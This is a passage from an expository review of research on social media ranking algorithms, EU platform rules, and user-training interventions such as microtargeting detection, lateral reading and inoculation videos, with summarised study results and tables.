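Lorenz-Spreen has since studied feeds directly. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) first had 497 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that could soon be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 995 people then stated their beliefs before and after reading three posts on each topic.

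The researchers chose those three posts in one of five ways. Some participants got a random selection, and some got the posts with the most votes of any kind. Personalised engagement-based ranking, which imitates current platforms, gave liberals the posts that liberals had upvoted most, and did the same for conservatives. Bridging-based ranking chose posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes. Intelligence-based ranking chose arguments that a participant's own side tended to neglect. For example, a liberal would see posts that many conservatives had upvoted and many liberals had passed over without voting.

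The researchers measured consensus by how far the spread of beliefs narrowed. They measured accuracy by the squared difference between a group's average belief, from 0 to 100, and the outcome, which counted as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, if the average for an event that happened rose from 60 to 65, the squared error fell from 1,600 to 1,225. They then drew thousands of groups of 100 participants from each condition and calculated how often a group with one ranking did better than a group with another, with 50% meaning no difference.

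| Compared with | Bridging-based: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35% | 67% |
| Most votes of any kind | 38% | 17% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – |

Bridging-based ranking produced more consensus than a feed imitating current platforms, but less than a random selection. Intelligence-based ranking beat three of the other four rankings but lost heavily to a feed of the posts with the most votes, even though participants found that feed the least civil. Burton and colleagues describe both ideas as partially supported. Their rule for partial support was lenient, since a ranking had to beat only one of the other four more than 51% of the time. The effects also varied widely by topic, and three predictions are too few to show which ranking would make people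 more accurate in general. The 2026 version of *Simple changes to content curation algorithms* reaches the same mixed conclusion.

Personalised engagement had more consistent results. It led to less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any of the alternatives, but participants rated the posts it showed as the most insightful. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen stresses that the team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms, and that a better algorithm would be of little value if users left the platform.

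Experiments on real platforms confirm that ranking can affect political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, and reduced hostility between supporters of the two American parties by about 0.03 standard deviations.

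### Control over one's own feed

The 2020 proposal on self-nudging was meant to let people adjust the ranking themselves, but none of these experiments let participants do so. Burton's findings give some reason to doubt the proposal, because people who judge a feed by how insightful it seems might choose the settings that leave them worst informed.

Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, tested how offering users control affects them when the content stays the same. Half the participants could choose to filter out toxic political content on a fictional platform, and then everyone rated the same posts. People who had the choice were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it. The researchers think the choice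 raised expectations and made people more critical of what they saw.

Since the posts were identical, the experiment can't show how people would react to a filter that removed hostile posts. A follow-up comes closer to testing this, and found that participants who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than did participants who saw a mixture of positive and negative ones. People may still value control for its own sake, as the greater satisfaction suggests. But these results mean that platforms can't assume users will stop complaining once they have chosen their settings.

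Many people never use such settings. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports that only 26% of people say they have ever used the controls that reduce sensitive content. Of those who knew about the controls but did not use them, 26% said they lacked the time and 14% found them too complex. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users choice* reports an experiment in which a default setting influenced what people chose, and few changed their choice when the researchers later invited them to review it. Gauthier and colleagues found that 76% of their participants were already using X's algorithmic feed, the default, although the chronological feed was only a tab away.

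### What platforms and the EU have adopted

Several of the proposed changes now exist in some form. According to the 2020 paper, some platforms had already taken steps in the directions it suggested, so their existence is not evidence that the paper influenced anyone.

Twitter, now X, began to show public view counts in December 2022. Readers can therefore compare a post's likes with its views, though they have to work out the ratio themselves, and one person can be counted more than once. The social network Bluesky lets people choose among feeds that other users have built. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the news aggregator Sill as an example of a feed based on quality. Sill ranks links by how often people in a user's network on Bluesky or Mastodon have shared them. This is an exogenous cue of the kind the 2020 paper recommended, but it also relies on the narrow circle of contacts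 that, according to the paper, causes the false-consensus effect. X's Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts, uses a bridging algorithm to select notes that people with different views find helpful.

EU law covers part of the proposal on transparent feeds. Article 27 of the 2022 Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others. Platforms do not have to offer a choice of ranking, but those that do must let users switch easily where the ranked content appears. These requirements are much weaker than the paper's mock-up, which displayed a score beside every post, and few people read terms and conditions.

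Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer users at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. A chronological feed is enough to comply. Users do not get the right to adjust the weight of each criterion or to favour well-sourced articles, and a platform may keep the profiled feed as its default.

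## Can users be taught to protect themselves?

One attraction of boosts is that a school, a website or even a printed flyer can teach a skill without the platform's help, whereas changing a news feed requires the platform's agreement. A lesson could make people better at a task, reduce their false beliefs or change what they share, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

### Spotting targeted advertisements

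Microtargeting means tailoring messages to personal traits that an advertiser infers from a user's data. The 2020 paper suggested that people could learn to detect it, and three of its authors soon tested the idea. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues showed ten advertisements for beauty products to British women aged 18 to 40. Five targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five targeted introverts. Participants said whether each advertisement targeted their personality. An extravert was right if she said yes to an extravert advertisement or no to an introvert one, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

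The first experiment's analysis covered 284 women. About half, the boosted group, began by answering eight questions about how extraverted they were. They then learned whether they counted as extraverts or introverts and how they compared with 100 random people, and had to stay on that screen for a minute. The control group did the same with a questionnaire about how readily they use technology. The boosted group judged 90% of the advertisements correctly, compared with 64% for the control group.

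The second experiment, with 544 participants in the analysis, tested which part of the exercise mattered. This time, no participants learned their scores until after they had judged the advertisements.

| Exercise before judging the advertisements | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Description of extraversion and questionnaire about it | 83% |
| Description of extraversion only | 72% |
| Description of the technology trait only | 70% |
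| Description of the technology trait and questionnaire about it | 67% |

Reading about extraversion made no detectable difference. Answering questions about it did, except among moderately extraverted women, who seem to have needed the feedback as well.

The exercise clearly improved participants' ability to identify advertisements targeted at them, but under easy conditions. Participants knew that every advertisement targeted one personality type or another, and they had just been thinking about the relevant trait. On a real platform, users don't know whether an advertiser is targeting their extraversion, their anxieties or nothing at all. The 90% figure also overstates the ability, because the researchers scored answers against the same personality result they had just shown to the boosted group. A woman near the middle of the scale who had just read that she was an extravert knew which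 advertisements would be scored as targeting her. The second experiment avoided this problem and found a smaller gain.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues use the failure of the description to distinguish two kinds of transparency. Under nominal transparency, a platform discloses information without regard for whether people can find, understand or use it. Their example is Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button, which gave superficial information, and only to users who clicked on it. Effective transparency demonstrably helps users understand what a platform does with their data and act on that knowledge. By that standard, the ranking criteria that EU law requires platforms to include in their terms and conditions are only nominally transparent until somebody shows that users understand them.

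### Does knowing about targeting make it less persuasive?

The 2021 study did not measure whether women who recognised a targeted advertisement were less persuaded by it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, but they used warnings instead of a questionnaire. Lewandowsky worked on both studies.

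In three studies of 666, 432 and 669 people, participants read the text of 15 British political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched the participant's level of openness to experience, a personality trait, and five did not. Five of the matched advertisements came with a pop-up warning about possible microtargeting, which participants had to close. Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a five-point scale.

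| Average persuasiveness | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, no warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Matched, with warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Unmatched | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |

In the first study, matching made an advertisement 0.21 points more persuasive, and the warning reduced that effect by only 0.02 points. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the third study, where it was barely significant.

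The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, because failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. They counted any effect within 0.126 points of zero as negligible, then checked whether the whole confidence interval for the warning's effect fell inside that range. It did in all three studies. In the first, the interval ran from −0.085 to 0.033.

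However, the "negligible" range was wide relative to the advantage from matching, which the researchers' models put at only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning's effect could cancel more than half of that advantage and still count as negligible. In the third study, the warning's estimated effect was over a third of the advantage. The researchers also had not planned the test in advance. The studies therefore show that a warning leaves much of the advantage in place, but they are weaker evidence that it has no effect.

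A warning is also quite different from the 2021 exercise, because participants only saw a message that an advertisement seemed tailored to them and did not have to learn or practise anything. The 2021 questionnaire made people think about themselves and then work out the targeting, which might give them more reason to resist it. Recognising the targeting could also fail to help, or even backfire. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that the targeting relied on surveys they had answered, which people tend to mind less than covert tracking. The researchers propose testing warnings and boosts together.

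### Lateral reading and the risks of searching

There is much more evidence that people can learn lateral reading. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments that taught people to assess the credibility of sources. The average improvement was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading did best of the four approaches compared. Results varied so much that another such study could plausibly find anything from a small harm to a large benefit. Lessons worked better when learners practised on the open internet.

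Most of the encouraging studies of lateral reading took place in classrooms. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 136 college students who learned fact-checkers' methods in a civics course with 94 who took the usual course. The first group was more likely to read laterally and judged information better. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a randomised study across an urban school district, in which students who practised lateral reading also became better at judging credibility.

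However, telling people to search without teaching them how can make them more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, mostly within three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" judgements, in percentage points.

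| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles, low-quality sources | True articles, mainstream sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +8.1 | No clear effect |
| Same articles, months later | +6.6 | +11.5 | No clear effect |
| Articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +8.5 | No clear effect |
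| Searches tracked by a browser extension | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to "false". Searching also had a benefit, because it raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources at least as much as belief in false ones. But people are usually told to search so that they will doubt false stories, and here searching made them more likely to believe those stories.

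Aslett and colleagues think the cause is "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little reliable material. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another, while fact-checkers may take weeks to respond or never respond. In the fifth experiment, 38% of people who searched for information about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true article. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results were at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the search results, and people who search badly may also be easier to mislead.

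The wording of a search matters too. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For one false article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable result, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered".

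These findings expose a weakness in the 2020 paper's decision tree, although the participants did not use it. The last question requires readers to search for other reports of a story. If several poor sites have copied a false story, readers will find those copies. In the earlier illustration, about 6% of unsound articles passed all four questions. If searches always turned up copies, the last question would filter out no unsound articles, and 12.5% would pass. It would be safer to count only reports from outlets that readers have separate grounds to trust, and to tell readers not to paste the headline into the search box.

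A German trial suggests that better instructions can avoid the harm. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, published in July 2026, reports results from a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. One group learned lateral reading to judge news outlets, and another learned a search strategy for checking individual claims. Both became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the improvements were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both also seemed to search more, and neither intervention backfired. Lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, and the search strategy increased trust in trustworthy ones. The gains were small, however, and adults outside a classroom have no teacher to make them practise.

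### Lessons beside the search results

In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested a search-engine counterpart to the decision tree's pop-up, a sidebar that showed tips at set moments. For example, users saw a tip to add "systematic review" to a medical query after their first search, and a tip to compare sources when they returned from a page. Each of the 170 participants had to answer one medical question, such as whether probiotics help treat eczema.

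People with the sidebar opened 2.6 results on average, compared with 1.3 without it, and made 2.0 searches, compared with 1.1. But 73% of each group answered correctly. The tips seemed to help a little with hard questions and hurt a little with easy ones, perhaps because they led people to doubt a correct first answer. The sidebar was there until the study ended, so the study does not show whether anyone kept the habit without it. An earlier study, *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, 2025), also found that boosts had limited impact on how people searched when checking news.

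A chatbot that taught by asking questions did no better. In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people searched for the answer to a medical question. Of those who saw ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly. The share was 43.2% among those who also saw an AI-written summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer, and 52.2% among those who saw that summary with a chatbot that coached them in checking sources. Bink and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have offset some of the summary's influence. That is possible, but its users still did worse than people with ordinary results. Although this difference was not statistically significant by the study's strict standard, that does not show the two groups were equal.

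The coaching also took time away from checking. People spent about three minutes talking to the chatbot, and only 42% opened any search result, compared with 85% of those who saw ordinary results. Across the whole study, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, while those who opened none were right 40% of the time. Some users said the questions had made them think, but others just wanted an answer.

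### Inoculation on a real platform

Researchers have repeatedly found that a short inoculation video about emotional manipulation helps people recognise such manipulation. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested whether the video also changes what people post. They listed 967,640 Twitter accounts that followed people whose tweets other users had flagged as misinformation. In advertising campaigns in 2021 and 2022, they aimed the 30-second video at one group of accounts and a video about children's learning at another.

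Neither campaign produced a meaningful change. In the first, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites. In the second, the researchers found no consistent reduction in angry, fearful or sad posts. Some comparisons were statistically significant, but in the wrong direction, and with 576 comparisons a few such results would occur by chance.

Most of the people in the study never saw the video, so Roozenbeek and colleagues do not conclude that it fails. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the accounts on the list and filled the remaining places with other users. Only about a quarter of the targeted users counted as having seen a video. That is about 7.5% of the sample, and the researchers could not identify them. If the video had reduced the number of links to unreliable sites that viewers posted by 10%, the total for the whole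 group would have fallen by only 0.75%, too little to detect when such posts are so rare.

This is a good reason not to treat the result as a failure of inoculation, but it does not show that better delivery would have made the video work. The researchers doubt that brief lessons can change sharing much. A lesson can stop someone from sharing a false post only if that person would have shared it by mistake, and many people share such posts out of habit or political loyalty. The person must also pay attention to the lesson and come across a false post before the lesson's effect wears off. A video might still help people disbelieve false posts they read, but researchers could not detect that by counting the posts people share.

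### How long do the lessons last?

The effects of many boosts fade quickly after the lesson ends, whereas a platform can repeat a nudge every time someone opens the app. According to research that Roozenbeek and colleagues cite, the effect of their video wears off within 48 hours, while the effects of inoculation games and quizzes can last several days or weeks. One quiz on spotting internet trolls changed people's behaviour on Twitter for a week, but they retweeted less of everything, so it may have made them more cautious without making them more discerning.

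Longer lessons have not solved the problem so far. In the German trial, the groups no longer differed detectably after two weeks, partly because the control group had also improved. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons on disinformation had no long-term effect on the ability of 459 Swedish upper secondary students to tell credible news from misleading news. Results for simpler skills are more hopeful. *From Tool to Teacher* (Elsweiler, 2026) cites a study in which people who received tips during a search still knew more about search features a week later.

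It is also unclear whether skill is what people lack. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. If most people can tell the difference when asked, it may be more useful to give them a reason to try than to teach them skills. This fits Guriev and colleagues' finding that a warning before sharing worked mainly by making people think about their reputation. But fact-checkers had already examined the false stories in the meta-analysis. It is harder to judge unfamiliar organisations with professional-looking websites, such as the American College of Pediatricians, which some historians trusted. Lateral reading is most useful in these cases.

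Lessons can also make people too suspicious. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found, in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, that common measures such as media-literacy tips could make people doubt true information as well as false. And only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received relevant training, according to a 2021 survey of 11 countries cited in *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025). Schools could reach far more people, but the Swedish results suggest that they would have to teach the subject repeatedly.
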